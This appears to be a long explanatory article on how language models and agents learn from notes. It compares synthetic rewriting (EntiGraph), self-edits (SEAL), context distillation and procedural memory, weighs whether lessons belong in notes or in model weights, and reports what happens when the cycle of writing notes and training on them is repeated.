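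A model's notes can state connections that the original text only implies. Suppose one sentence in a passage says that Anna Holt built a town's bridge, and a later sentence says that after a flood destroyed the bridge, builders used its stones for the town hall. A model with the passage in its context window can easily connect Holt to the town hall. A model trained on the passage may learn both facts but fail to combine them when asked whose bridge the town hall's stones came from. The note "The town hall contains stone from Anna Holt's bridge" adds that connection to the training data.

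Yang turns this idea into a simple mathematical model, which assumes that training memorizes every relation stated in the text and infers nothing further. If the source relates four entities in a chain, A to B, B to C and C to D, it covers three of the 12 ordered pairs. A note that follows the chain from A to D also states how A relates to C, which brings the total to five. A note about B and D adds a sixth. More notes add nothing, because the other six pairs run backward and the source has no chain in that direction.

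For a large collection, the share of pairs that the model knows after $t$ notes is approximately

$$\mathrm{Acc}(t) \approx p + C\Big(1 - \sum_{k} \mu(k)\,(1-a_k)^t\Big)$$

Here $p$ is the share of pairs stated in the source, and $C$ determines how much the notes can eventually add, which depends on how many pairs the chains can reach. The formula groups pairs by how soon they tend to appear in the notes, where $\mu(k)$ is the size of group $k$ and $a_k$ is how quickly the notes cover it. The curve rises steeply, then more slowly, then levels off. It fits the measured accuracy closely, although a formula with this many adjustable parameters could fit most smooth curves.

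About 23% of the two-token sequences in EntiGraph's text also appear in the originals, compared with 21% for the rephrased text. Although both differ from the originals in wording by about the same amount, the model learned much less from the rephrased text. This suggests that new connections between facts matter more than new wording.

Some of the gain could have come from GPT-4 Turbo's superior knowledge, so the researchers had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model about as capable as the learner, write 334 million tokens instead. The method still worked. Accuracy was lower for any given amount of text, but it rose at the same rate and eventually passed the 51.3% that GPT-4 scored from memory.

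The synthetic text also contains errors, and the model trains on them. The researchers checked 150 sentences and judged about half of them to be subjective. The source supported 94% of the rest. Search improved scores more than training did. The untrained Llama scored 60.4% when a search system supplied relevant extracts, about four points more than the trained model scored from memory. The trained model scored 62.6% with the same kind of search.

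### SEAL's two loops

The Stanford researchers designed EntiGraph's prompts by hand. In June 2025, MIT researchers published SEAL (Self-Adapting LLMs), which instead trains a model to write the kind of notes it learns most from. They call the text a model writes for its own training a self-edit. A self-edit changes the model's weights only through ordinary fine-tuning.

The passages came from SQuAD, a public collection of passages with questions and reference answers, and the model was Qwen2.5-7B. Suppose SEAL prompts the model to list the implications of the passage about Anna Holt's bridge. The model might write that the bridge stood for 28 years, that Holt was working as an engineer in 1874 and that the town hall is partly made of reused stone.

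In the inner loop, each line of the list becomes a separate training document. SEAL makes a copy of the model and fine-tunes it on these documents with LoRA, going over them ten times. It then asks the copy questions about the bridge without showing it the passage, and GPT-4.1 compares the answers with the reference answers. In symbols, with SFT for supervised fine-tuning,

$$\theta' = \mathrm{SFT}(\theta, \mathrm{SE})$$

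where $\theta$ stands for the current weights, $\mathrm{SE}$ for the self-edit and $\theta'$ for the weights of the fine-tuned copy.

SEAL writes five self-edits for the passage and tests each one on a fresh copy of the model. There are only about five questions per passage, so one lucky answer can change a score by 20 points. To reduce this noise, SEAL repeats each fine-tuning run three times and averages the results. If the five self-edits average 40%, 47%, 53%, 60% and 80%, SEAL keeps the one that scored 80%.

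The outer loop collects the best self-edit for each of 50 passages, then fine-tunes the original model to produce each one when given its passage. SEAL discards the copies trained on the notes, because this stage is meant to teach the model what useful notes look like, not facts about Holt's bridge. When a new passage arrives, the model writes notes in the improved style and is fine-tuned on them, without anyone having to supply questions.

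### The reward, and a simpler way to train on it

The general form of SEAL gives each self-edit a reward of either 1 or 0:

$$r(\mathrm{SE}, \tau, \theta_t) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if training on } \mathrm{SE} \text{ improves the model's score on } \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for the weights at round $t$ and $\tau$ for the test, in this case the questions about the passage. In the passage experiment, only the best of the five self-edits gets the reward of 1.

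The reward depends on the model as well as the notes. Notes that helped an earlier version may not help a later one that writes and learns differently. Zweiger and colleagues therefore used on-policy training, in which the current model writes all the self-edits and SEAL tests them on copies of that model, so they can't reuse scores from earlier rounds.

They first tried two common reinforcement-learning algorithms, GRPO and PPO, but found the training unstable. The paper doesn't analyze why. They settled on ReST-EM, a simpler method that samples several outputs, discards those without a reward and fine-tunes on the rest. If $K$ is the set of self-edits that earned a reward, and $C_s$ is the passage behind self-edit $s$, the weights change in the direction

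$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \sum_{s \in K} \nabla_{\theta}\log p_{\theta}(s \mid C_s)$$

The term $p_{\theta}(s \mid C_s)$ is the probability that the model would write self-edit $s$ after reading the passage $C_s$. Each step makes the rewarded self-edits more probable. Self-edits with a reward of 0 don't appear in the sum, so with 50 passages and five self-edits each, only 50 of the 250 count. Each step is therefore ordinary fine-tuning on good examples. The formula is an approximation because it ignores how changing the weights would change the rewards.

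### Writing notes and learning to write them

The main test used 200 new passages and 974 questions about them. In one version, the model studied one passage at a time and then answered questions about it. In the other, it studied all 200 passages in one training run, with five sets of notes for each. The table shows the percentage of questions the model answered correctly without seeing the passages.

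| What the model trained on | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| The passage and its own notes, before SEAL training | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| The passage and GPT-4.1's notes | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| The passage and its own notes, after SEAL training | 47.0 | 43.8 |

When the model trained on one passage at a time, writing notes added 6.2 points over training on the passage alone, and learning to write them added another 7.3. With 200 passages together, writing notes added 8.8 points and learning to write them added only 2.8, so about three-quarters of the gain came from notes the model could write before SEAL trained it. The 2.8 points amount to about 27 of 974 questions, not far above what chance could produce.

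The paper emphasizes that SEAL's notes beat those of GPT-4.1, a much larger model. The lead is 0.7 points with single passages, which is well within the margin of error, and 4.4 points with all 200 together. GPT-4.1 also worked from the basic instruction to list implications, and an appendix to the paper shows that this instruction makes a big difference. Zweiger and colleagues tried four others on the single-passage test:

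| Instruction | Before training | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| List implications | 39.7 | 43.7 | 47.0 |
| Write a long list of implications | 49.3 | 52.4 | 51.8 |
| Write a very long list | 45.0 | 51.5 | 52.1 |
| Rewrite the passage in a few different ways | 49.4 | 55.3 | 55.6 |
| Rewrite it as questions and answers | 37.3 | 42.8 | 48.7 |

Asking for a long list raised the score to 49.3% without any SEAL training, which is higher than the 47.0% reached after two rounds of training with the basic instruction. The model may have partly learned to write more, since the notes in one of the paper's examples grew much longer with training. But length can't explain everything, because very long lists scored lower than long ones before training.

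Training still improved on the better instructions. It raised the score for the rewriting instruction from 49.4% to 55.6%, the best result in the paper. The paper reports a gain of roughly 6 to 11 points for every instruction, but the gain for the long list was 2.5 points. A developer with little time would do well to try a few instructions before training.

Rewriting worked for SEAL but rephrasing worked poorly for Yang, probably because they used different amounts of text. SEAL's model rewrote a short passage a few times, while Yang's team produced about 29 tokens of rephrased text for every token of the original. A model can learn a lot from the first few versions of a text even if later ones add little. SQuAD's questions also tend to be about facts that a passage states directly, so answering them may depend less on new connections between facts.

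Most of SEAL's improvement came early. With three of the five instructions, the second round added less than a point or lowered the score. With the basic instruction it added 3.3 points after 4.0 in the first, and Zweiger and colleagues report diminishing returns in further rounds. They suggest that the model quickly settles on a style that breaks a passage into simple facts. The outer loop does make the model better at a step in its own learning, which is more than an agent gets from a stored lesson about logging in. But in these runs the better note-writer didn't go on to make larger improvements in the next round. (Other systems run for more rounds, and some of them get worse.)

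### Choosing settings for puzzles

A self-edit can also specify how to train. In a second experiment, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct worked on ARC puzzles, the colored-grid problems that ArcMemo's notes were meant to help with. It filled in a short form instead of writing notes, choosing how fast to learn, how many times to go over the data, and whether to create extra examples by rotating, resizing or otherwise transforming the given ones. SEAL then fine-tuned a copy of the model with those settings and rewarded the form if the copy solved the puzzle.

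The model solved none of the test puzzles just by reading the examples. When it chose its own settings, 20% of its attempts succeeded before SEAL training and 72.5% after. With a setting researchers designed by hand, it solved all the puzzles.

The experiment used only 11 training puzzles and eight test puzzles. The model wrote five self-edits for each test puzzle, so 72.5% means 29 successes in 40 attempts, and 20% means eight. Attempts at the same puzzle are likely to succeed or fail together. The researchers had picked puzzles that this model could solve with good settings, which partly explains the perfect score for the hand-designed setting. Because that setting was the same for every puzzle, the model may have learned one good setting without working out what each puzzle required.

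### What the training costs, and what it erases

A typical reward in reinforcement learning takes little compute. Checking a math answer, for example, may only require comparing two strings of text. But SEAL has to fine-tune and test a copy of the model for every reward, which takes 30 to 45 seconds.

A round with 50 passages has 250 self-edits, and SEAL runs each one three times, for a total of 750 runs. Zweiger and colleagues report that a round takes about six hours on two H100s, chips designed for training AI. Each round yields 50 examples to learn from, so each example takes about seven minutes to produce. This is practical for a model with seven billion weights and passages of about a paragraph, but larger models and longer documents would need more computing time.

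Forgetting is a more serious obstacle to using SEAL on a running system. In most of the experiments, the model started from the same weights for each passage and never had to retain the previous one. Zweiger and colleagues also ran a test that kept the changes, fine-tuning the model on its notes about eight passages in turn. After each update, the model answered questions about all the earlier passages. Its scores on them gradually fell but didn't collapse completely, and the training hadn't rewarded the model for remembering.

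The researchers suggest adding a penalty for forgetting to the reward, or restricting updates so that they interfere less with earlier knowledge. Another possible remedy is to save all the notes and retrain on the full set whenever new material arrives, since the model in the run with 200 passages retained a good deal when it studied everything together. But each update would then take more compute as the collection grew, and the operator would still have to maintain a memory store.

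### Who supplied the questions

MIT News' *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge* compares SEAL to a student who writes study sheets, and says that the model "quizzes itself" on each one. The model does write its own notes, but it doesn't quiz itself, because the questions and reference answers came from SQuAD and GPT-4.1 did the grading. In the puzzle experiment, the reward was based on the known solution.

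The reward determines what the model learns to put in its notes, and it depends on questions whose writers had already decided what was worth knowing about each passage. If SQuAD's questions are mostly about names and dates, SEAL will reward notes that help the model remember names and dates, even if a reader would have taken away something else. The supplied answers also limit the damage from bad notes, a protection that an agent grading its own work lacks. If the model's notes give the wrong date for a bridge's construction, a copy that studies them will answer with the wrong date, so those notes are unlikely to be rewarded.

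Zweiger and colleagues also acknowledge that the outer loop can't train on documents that come without questions. They propose having the model write its own questions while the passage is still in its context, but they didn't test this.

The SEAL experiment compared notes by a small model with notes by GPT-4.1 as study material for the small model. It did not test whether the small model could answer questions better than GPT-4.1, so MIT News goes further than the experiment when it also says that SEAL let a small model outperform much larger ones. Zweiger told MIT News that fully deployed self-adapting models were still far off.

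### What later versions changed

People chose the format that SEAL's model fills in, and that choice mattered about as much as the training. Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026) let the model invent its own format in *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*. They used Qwen3-8B because earlier models often failed to produce usable training data and settings. In each round, the model wrote five templates, each containing an instruction for writing notes and the settings for training on them. It then filled in every template three times for each of 50 SQuAD passages. Templates and notes that led to good results became more likely in later rounds.

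In one version, the model had no record of earlier templates and did about as well as SEAL's basic instruction to list implications. In the other, it could see an archive of the two best and two worst templates so far, and it did better, peaking at 45.1%. Cheong and colleagues had started the archive with SEAL's own best and worst templates, so this model could see good human designs from the beginning. The human-written instruction to rewrite the passage reached 50.3%. These scores aren't directly comparable with SEAL's, partly because Cheong and colleagues trained only on the notes, not the passage.

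The templates soon became alike in both versions. The archive protected the model from bad rounds for a while, but it could also speed up the loss of variety, presumably because the model kept imitating the same winners. Cheong and colleagues suggest rewarding templates for being new as well as for working. Any system that trains on its own best outputs could have the same problem, since a model that has stopped trying different kinds of notes can't discover a better kind.

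In *Agentic-TTT*, Lu and Kankanhalli (2026) studied when a model should train itself. They gave Qwen2.5-7B a stream of 176 questions from eight areas and compared several ways of fine-tuning it during use. Applying SEAL to every question raised accuracy on questions about passages from 4.0% to 46.7%, but lowered math from 52.6% to 15.8% and coding from 25.0% to 1.4%. The overall score fell slightly, from 25.6% to 24.8%. A math problem usually comes with no document to learn from, and training on text about the problem may only disturb skills the model already has. Each area had only about 22 questions on average, but losses this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

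Lu and Kankanhalli then trained the model to decide for each question whether to answer directly, fine-tune with one of five methods or reuse the result of earlier fine-tuning. The overall score rose to 51.0%, and the model improved in all eight areas. On passages, however, it scored 38.7%, below the 46.7% it reached when it always used SEAL. The researchers chose mostly questions on which some form of fine-tuning helps, so the gain would probably be smaller on ordinary requests.

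Their system also handles forgetting differently. It leaves the original weights unchanged and stores each round of fine-tuning as a separate set of LoRA weights, with a description of what the set is for, so new training can't overwrite old training. But the model has to pick the right set for each question, much as an agent with a memory store has to find the right note.

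## Should an agent's lessons stay in notes or be trained into the weights?

An agent that learns to log in before opening invoices can save that lesson as a note, or its developers can train the lesson into its weights. SEAL trains a model on the text of its notes, which suits facts about a passage better than lessons about how to act. For lessons about how to act, researchers often use context distillation, which trains a model to behave without the notes as it does with them in context. They can compare training with note-keeping by also putting the same notes in the context window. Training tends to work better than notes for lessons that hold almost everywhere, but worse for lessons that depend on the situation.

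### A teacher with notes and a student without

Context distillation usually starts with two copies of one model. One, the teacher, gets the notes and the task, while the other, the student, gets only the task. In the invoice example, only the teacher's prompt includes the advice to log in first.

At every step, a language model gives each possible next token a probability. Training compares the teacher's probabilities with the student's at each token of an attempt and adjusts the student's weights to bring the two closer. The teacher's weights normally stay fixed.

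This procedure works without anyone supplying correct answers, but it doesn't filter out bad notes. If a false note leads the teacher to the wrong page, training will teach the student to go there too.

The usual measure of the gap between two sets of probabilities, $P$ and $Q$, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{w} P(w)\log\frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}$$

The sum runs over every possible next token $w$, and it is zero when $P$ and $Q$ are identical. Each term is weighted by $P(w)$, so swapping $P$ and $Q$ gives a different number.

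In off-policy training, the teacher writes the attempts and the student learns to match them. With $x$ for the task, $m$ for the notes, $y$ for the attempt, $\pi_T$ for the teacher and $\pi_\theta$ for the student, training minimizes the forward KL divergence:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{off}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_T(\cdot \mid m, x)}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_T(\cdot \mid m, x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

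In on-policy training, the student writes the attempts and the teacher only scores them. Training then minimizes the reverse KL divergence, with the two models in the opposite order:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{on}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_T(\cdot \mid m, x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

### What the two objectives penalize

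Forward KL is large when the student gives little probability to something the teacher would often do. Reverse KL is large when the student gives a lot of probability to something the teacher would rarely do. Suppose the notes mention two ways to reach an invoice, and compare two possible students:

| Next step | Teacher | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log in from the home page | 60% | 40% | 98% |
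| Follow the link in the supplier's email | 39% | 30% | 1% |
| Open the invoices page directly | 1% | 30% | 1% |
| Forward KL | | 0.31 | 1.13 |
| Reverse KL | | 0.78 | 0.44 |

Student A has learned both working methods but still makes the old mistake 30% of the time. Student B makes it as rarely as the teacher does, but has almost stopped using one of the two methods. Forward KL favors A and reverse KL favors B. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* that reverse KL is the better choice because a student too small to copy the teacher fully will otherwise spread its probability over too many options. The drawback is less variety, and Student B would need the method it has nearly dropped if the login page were down.

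The result also depends on whose attempts the student learns from. A teacher with the login note goes straight to the login page, so its attempts never show what to do after the error. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) calls this the main weakness of off-policy training, because the student can end up in situations the teacher rarely encounters. In on-policy training, the student opens the invoices page, gets the error, and learns from the teacher's probabilities to go back and log in.

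Scoring every possible token takes a lot of compute, so Ye and colleagues compare only the 256 tokens to which the student gives the highest probability. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) describes a version that takes less compute because it uses only the token the student generated. The reward is positive if the teacher gave that token a higher probability than the student did, and negative if the teacher's probability was lower.

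### The same lessons in the prompt and in the weights

Ye and colleagues had Qwen3-8B solve math problems and write general lessons from its solutions, without seeing the correct answers. One lesson was that modular arithmetic often reveals repeating patterns. The researchers tested the model with a list of these lessons in its prompt, then distilled the same list into the weights.

They repeated this with smaller models on two games, leaving out some rules so that the models had to discover them. In Frozen Lake, the player crosses a grid without falling into a hole. In Sokoban, the player pushes a box onto a target. One of the notes on Frozen Lake wrongly describes the holes as walls, although its advice to avoid them is still sound. The table shows the percentage of problems solved or games won.

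| Model and task | No notes | Notes in the prompt | Off-policy distillation | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, math | 75.0 | 77.6 | 78.5 | 79.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Frozen Lake | 6.3 | 20.2 | 22.9 | 26.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban | 9.4 | 48.4 | 51.6 | 53.9 |

Distillation did better than the notes every time, but the comparison favored it. The researchers saved the model every two training steps and reported the version with the highest test score, which they couldn't do for an untrained model with notes. The Frozen Lake scores also varied by several points from one list of notes to another.

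The quality of the notes could matter more than whether they stayed in the prompt or were trained into the weights. For Sokoban, the researchers had tried many lists of notes on separate games and kept the best. When they did the same for Frozen Lake, the score with notes in the prompt rose from 20.2% to 31.4%, a bigger gain than on-policy distillation gave with lists picked at random.

*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group at Microsoft Research, always used the last version of the model, which removes the advantage. Its method is designed for agents already in use. The developer's servers receive the agent's records of its attempts, extract lessons from them and distill the lessons into the weights, without needing access to the environment where the agent works. On Sokoban, the model won 7.5% of games without notes,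 18.2% with notes in the prompt and 21.4% after distillation. On Frozen Lake, the figures for the smaller model were 7.3%, 23.8% and 31.1%.

Frozen Lake is an easy test for training. The grid is three squares by three with two holes, and if the start and goal are in opposite corners, as the game's original instructions say, only 21 arrangements are possible. The 128 test maps must then repeat one another, and the training games almost certainly included the same arrangements, so some of the gain from training may come from learning the maps.

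Both papers explain why a student could outperform a teacher that has the notes in its prompt. During distillation, the student practices on many tasks that the notes were not drawn from. Adding notes to the prompt also eventually stops helping. Dong and colleagues found that the pass rate leveled off as the notes filled the context window, and that distilling the notes at that point raised the pass rate further.

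Writing lessons was necessary in both studies. Putting raw records of Sokoban games in the prompt raised the score only to 10.9%, and distilling them into the weights brought it back to 7.8%. In math, putting past solutions in the prompt lowered accuracy from 75.1% to 70.5%, while lessons drawn from such solutions raised it to 77.4%.

On-policy training also caused less forgetting. After the model learned Frozen Lake, its score on IF-Eval, a test of following instructions, fell from 67.3% to 65.1% with off-policy training and to 67.1% with on-policy training. The math experiment showed no clear difference. Keeping the teacher fixed was more important. On Sokoban, the model scored 53.9% with a fixed teacher and 18.8% when Ye and colleagues let the teacher change along with the student.

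### Notes as a training aid

Models can also be trained with notes in their prompts. In *Notes to Self*, Liu, Li and Dubrawski (2026) built a library of strategies and warnings from models' attempts at MATH, a collection of competition problems. They retrieved notes from the library while the model answered questions, and also added notes to the prompts during reinforcement learning. The notes improved performance on tests of math and logic, and the models' own notes worked as well as notes from a stronger teacher.

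In reinforcement learning with notes, the model reads a note, attempts the problem and gets a reward for succeeding. This can teach it to use notes better, whereas context distillation trains a student model to work without them. An operator who plans to keep a memory store may well prefer this kind of reinforcement learning.

*Procedural Memory Distillation* (Liu, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) also uses notes as a training aid, but only the teacher sees them, and the finished model works without them. The method, PMD, keeps three levels of notes. The lowest, called experience, holds attempts and their results. Insights are strategies and lessons about a single problem, and behaviors are patterns that recur across related problems. As the student improves, its new attempts go into the notes, which then guide the next step of training.

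PMD builds on SDPO, a method in which the teacher sees an error message or a correct attempt at the same problem, but no stored notes. Liu, Bansal and colleagues tested several versions with Qwen3-8B on SciKnowEval, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The scores are percentages.

| Version | Science | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47.9 | 27.1 |
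| Fixed model reading notes that keep growing | 54.0 | 35.9 |
| Training with notes written once at the start | 65.0 | 47.5 |
| Training without stored notes (SDPO) | 74.4 | 47.9 |
| Training with notes that are thrown away after each step | 75.7 | 48.1 |
| Training with notes that keep growing (PMD) | 77.2 | 51.7 |

Training without any stored notes already reached 74.4%, so most of the gap between 54.0% and 77.2% comes from training on attempts that a verifier has checked. The paper concludes that updating the notes alone is not enough, but this gap is weaker evidence for weights over notes than it looks. The notes add 2.8 points in science and 3.8 in programming. For OLMo3-Instruct-7B, another open model, they add 3.8 and 6.1 points respectively.

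In science, the notes written once at the start led to worse results than having no notes. They came from the untrained model, so they probably described mistakes that the student had stopped making. In programming, these notes made almost no difference.

The three levels also had different effects in the two settings. For the fixed model on science, attempts alone gave 55.9%, adding insights gave 58.3%, and then adding behaviors lowered the score to 57.2%. (This comparison used its own retrieval setting, so the 57.2% doesn't match the table.) With distillation, the score rose at each step, from 74.3% to 75.7% to 77.2%. The most general notes seem more useful for training than for reading, although the last gain came mainly from one subject, materials science.

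Some of PMD's lead over SDPO may come from longer reasoning rather than from the notes. The lead was largest in biology, where a typical PMD answer was 474 tokens long and a typical SDPO answer 185. Liu, Bansal and colleagues compared matched answers by hand and found that the model used much of the extra length to go through the options and reject the wrong ones, and they attribute this to the notes. Length alone doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning wrote even longer answers and scored lower.

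Their early biology notes also included many shortcuts, such as test-taking tips and references to answer letters. Automatic filters flagged about 39% of the insights as shortcuts. After the researchers added rules against them, the share fell to about 3%. One advantage of keeping lessons in notes is that anyone who reads them can see such shortcuts.

### Sorting lessons by kind

An agent usually learns several things from one attempt at a task. In a weather app, it may learn where the search field is and that it has to tap "Add" on a preview to save a city. Wu, Ding and Huang (2026), in *Not All Experience Belongs in the Weights*, suspected that earlier comparisons disagreed because they put whole attempts into notes or weights. They split the attempts into four kinds of item and tested each kind both in notes and in the weights.

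They used three models, each with seven or eight billion weights, and two test environments: MobileGym, a simulated phone with 20 apps, and AndroidWorld, which uses real Android apps. A program checked whether the agent had done each task. For the notes route, the system retrieved the five items that best matched the current state of the app. For the weights route, they fine-tuned the model with LoRA on examples made from the same items. The last column shows how many more points the weights route gained on MobileGym than the notes route.

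| Kind of item | What it records | Recurrence | State-conditionality | Weights minus notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locator | Where a button or field is | 0.39 | 0.10 | +4.9 |
| Procedure | A short sequence of actions | 0.05 | 0.66 | −4.2 |
| State fact | What must be true before an action works | 0.32 | 0.56 | −4.1 |
| Lesson | An action that failed and the one that worked instead | 0.45 | 0.53 | +1.5 |

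Both routes helped with every kind of item. Locators helped more when trained into the weights (6.7 points, versus 1.8 as notes), while procedures helped more as notes (5.2 points, versus 1.0 in the weights). The result for lessons is less certain, because the margin of error included zero in half of the comparisons.

The two middle columns show the properties that, according to Wu and colleagues, decide where an item belongs. Recurrence is the share of unrelated tasks in the same app in which the item comes up again. A search field may come up in many tasks, while the steps for saving a city rarely do. Fine-tuning changes the weights a little for each example, so the model gets more practice with items that recur.

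State-conditionality measures how much an item depends on the app's state. Suppose the next action in a procedure is the same for 90% of pairs of nearly identical states, but only 45% of pairs of loosely similar ones. The procedure's state-conditionality is then $1 - 0.45/0.90 = 0.5$. An item that is right in any state scores close to zero and can safely be trained into the weights. Training in an item that is right only in some states would lead the agent to apply it in the wrong ones.

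With $r$ for recurrence and $\kappa$ for state-conditionality, the fitted rule is

$$s = 11.29\,r - 5.73\,\kappa - 1.28$$

An item goes into the weights if $s$ is positive and stays in the notes otherwise. Locators score about 2.5 and procedures about −4.5, while state facts and lessons score close to zero.

The paper emphasizes that the rule picked the better route in all 24 comparisons when it was fitted without data from the model it was tested on. This is weaker evidence than 24 separate tests would be, because each kind of item had similar properties on all three models, so the rule mostly had to separate the same four points each time.

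The researchers' other tests are more convincing. They split lessons into two halves by how often they recurred, and did the same with state facts. In both cases, the half that recurred more did better when trained into the weights, while the other half did better as notes. When they made eight copies of every procedure before fine-tuning, the advantage of notes shrank from 4.2 points to 0.8. When they retrieved procedures by the wording of the task and ignored the state of the app, most of the benefit of the notes disappeared.

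Sorting the items this way raised the average success rate on MobileGym from the original models' 19.2% to 33.2%. Putting everything in notes gave 28.5%, putting everything in the weights gave 28.0%, and putting each kind in the wrong place gave 24.3%. Fine-tuning on whole successful attempts reached only 19.8%, so a developer who tried only that might conclude that training doesn't work.

Wu and colleagues also tried distilling procedures after running the agent with notes in view, which gained 2.6 points, half the gain from having the agent read the notes. Ye and Dong found the opposite, but their prompts asked for widely applicable lessons, such as "avoid the holes", which is useful on every map. These lessons recur and depend little on the situation, so under Wu's rule they would also go into the weights. The login note would probably stay in the store, because it applies to one supplier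 and only when the agent isn't logged in.

### When the weights already hold the lesson

Wu and colleagues replayed individual decisions with and without a note to see whether the note changed the agent's action. Before training, it did 42% of the time. After they trained the same content into the weights, that fell to 16% for locators, 15% for lessons and 22% for procedures. The drop was largest for the items that recurred most often.

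Most of this drop is harmless, since a note adds nothing if the agent already knows what to do. The drop becomes a problem when the agent's environment changes. The researchers trained agents on one version of a set of apps, then gave them correct notes about a newer version. The new notes alone raised the success rate by 3.3 points, and the outdated training alone lowered it by 8.4. With both, the agents scored between 2.7 and 12.7 points lower than with the notes alone.

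An operator can't rely on a new note to override an agent's earlier training. At the first step where the two called for different actions, the agents followed the note 52% of the time for items that rarely recurred and 43% of the time for items that often did. For the items that often recurred, they followed neither the note nor the training 36% of the time.

### Notes from another model

Qwen3-VL-8B also benefited from other models' procedures when it used them as notes, but not when it was fine-tuned on them. As notes, its own procedures raised its score by 3.6 points, those of a larger model in the same family by 4.8, and those of an unrelated model by 3.6. Fine-tuning on its own procedures raised its score by 0.9 points, but fine-tuning on the larger model's lowered it by 1.4 and on the unrelated model's by 7.5. Wu and colleagues attribute the losses to training on actions that the model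 wouldn't have taken itself. Most of the 0.9-point gain came from practice on familiar kinds of task, since fine-tuning only on the model's procedures for tasks of kinds it could already solve gave 0.6 points.

Other studies have found mixed results when one model uses another's notes. Dong and colleagues found that a small model did better on Frozen Lake with its own notes than with a larger model's, 23.8% against 18.0%. Ye and colleagues found that math notes from Qwen3-8B could make smaller models worse. But Liu, Bansal and colleagues found that science notes from the same model helped others of every size from 1.7 to 32 billion weights. Liu and Bansal's team showed each model only a few relevant notes, while Ye's team put a long list in the prompt, which a small model may struggle to use.

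The style of a note may also matter. *ReflectCAP* (2026), a study of image captioning, compared a model's notes on its own errors with GPT-4.1 mini's notes on the same errors. GPT-4.1 mini gave general advice, such as to avoid speculating about materials, while the model named specific mistakes, such as exaggerating how clear the water was. The paper suggests that different models respond better to different styles, so a stronger model doesn't always write more useful notes.

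### What an operator gives up

An operator can read, correct or delete a note, and can move a memory store to a new model. When a 32-billion-parameter successor was given procedures written by an 8-billion-parameter model as notes, its score rose by 3.2 points, but training the successor on those procedures lowered its score by 1.4 points. However, the agent has to find and read the right notes every time, and ACE's notes roughly doubled the amount of text the agent read on AppWorld.

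Once lessons are trained into the weights, a model can use them without any extra computation to look them up. Its responses can also get shorter. In one of Dong's experiments, they shrank to about 70% of their original length over three rounds of learning. The extra computation comes during training, and PMD's notes made each training step take 1.45 times as long as SDPO's.

Mistakes are harder to remove from weights than from notes. A developer can restore an earlier version of the model, but that also discards everything else it has learned since. Training separate LoRA weights for each batch of lessons limits the loss, but the developer still can't remove a single lesson from a batch. Lessons in weights also can't be read as text, so the developer may discover a bad one only from the agent's behavior.

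Deleting a note doesn't always undo its effects either. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) points out that a bad note can influence later attempts, and that the agent may then draw new notes from those attempts. Those new notes remain after the original is deleted. If the false login note had led the agent to write three more about the same supplier, the operator would have to find all four. Records of which attempts used which notes would make that possible, but if developers had already trained the model on any of those attempts, they would also have to retrain it.

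Repeated training is also risky. *Rethinking Continual Experience Internalization for Self-Evolving LLM Agents* reports that models trained with existing methods lose capability over several rounds. A cautious operator would start every lesson as a note and train on it only after it had proved useful across many tasks and seemed unlikely to change. The operator should keep the note after training, because the next model will need it.

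## What happens when the cycle of writing and training is repeated?

Most of the training gains described so far come from a single pass, or from tests that reset the model to its original weights each time. In *Rethinking Continual Experience Internalization for Self-Evolving LLM Agents* (June 2026), Jingwen Chen, Wenkai Yang and colleagues ran the whole cycle three times, with each round building on the last. With common methods, their agents improved in the first round and then got worse. One combination of methods kept its gains for all three rounds but added little after the first.

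### Three rounds of web research

The agents ran on Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. They answered questions by searching the web, opening pages, looking up academic papers, running Python and reading files. The training data was 15,000 examples from five public collections of questions that require web research. In each round, the current model attempted tasks and a language model summarized the attempts as notes. The next version was then trained by context distillation, with the current model as its teacher.

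Chen and colleagues used three tests. WebWalkerQA resembles part of the training material, while GAIA and the Chinese-language BrowseComp-ZH don't. The BrowseComp-ZH results show very little, because the smaller model scored 4.5% before training and no trained version of either model scored above 6.6%. The smaller model scored 16.6% on WebWalkerQA before training.

The first comparison was between notes about particular cases and notes that state general principles. "Log in from the home page of this supplier's site" is a case note, and "if a page returns an error, check whether the site requires a login" is a general note. Training on case notes helped in the first round, but after later rounds the agent performed worse than the untrained model. In a sample of the case notes, 93.9% contained names or phrases tied to one question, and 74.4% contained a web address or domain. Only 3.7% contained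 a reusable strategy, compared with 84.0% of the general notes.

General notes lasted longer, but they didn't stop the decline on their own. With general notes, on-policy training and one fixed set of notes for each attempt, the smaller model's score on WebWalkerQA fell from 29.0% after the first round to 22.5% after the second and 19.9% after the third.

### How a fixed set of notes taught the agent not to search

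An agent does web research in stages, from planning a search to checking what it finds and deciding when it has enough information to answer. A teacher given the same notes throughout sees advice about finishing before it has looked anything up. In the second comparison, a language model instead chose notes for each step, based on what the agent had done so far.

After one round with notes the Qwen model wrote itself, the agent scored 31.2% with notes chosen for each step and 23.2% with a fixed set. (The paper's full table lists 29.0% and 21.0% for the first round. The difference is unexplained, but the gap is eight points either way.) By the third round, the agent trained with a fixed set answered without using any tool in 63.82% of cases, while the agent trained with notes chosen for each step never did.

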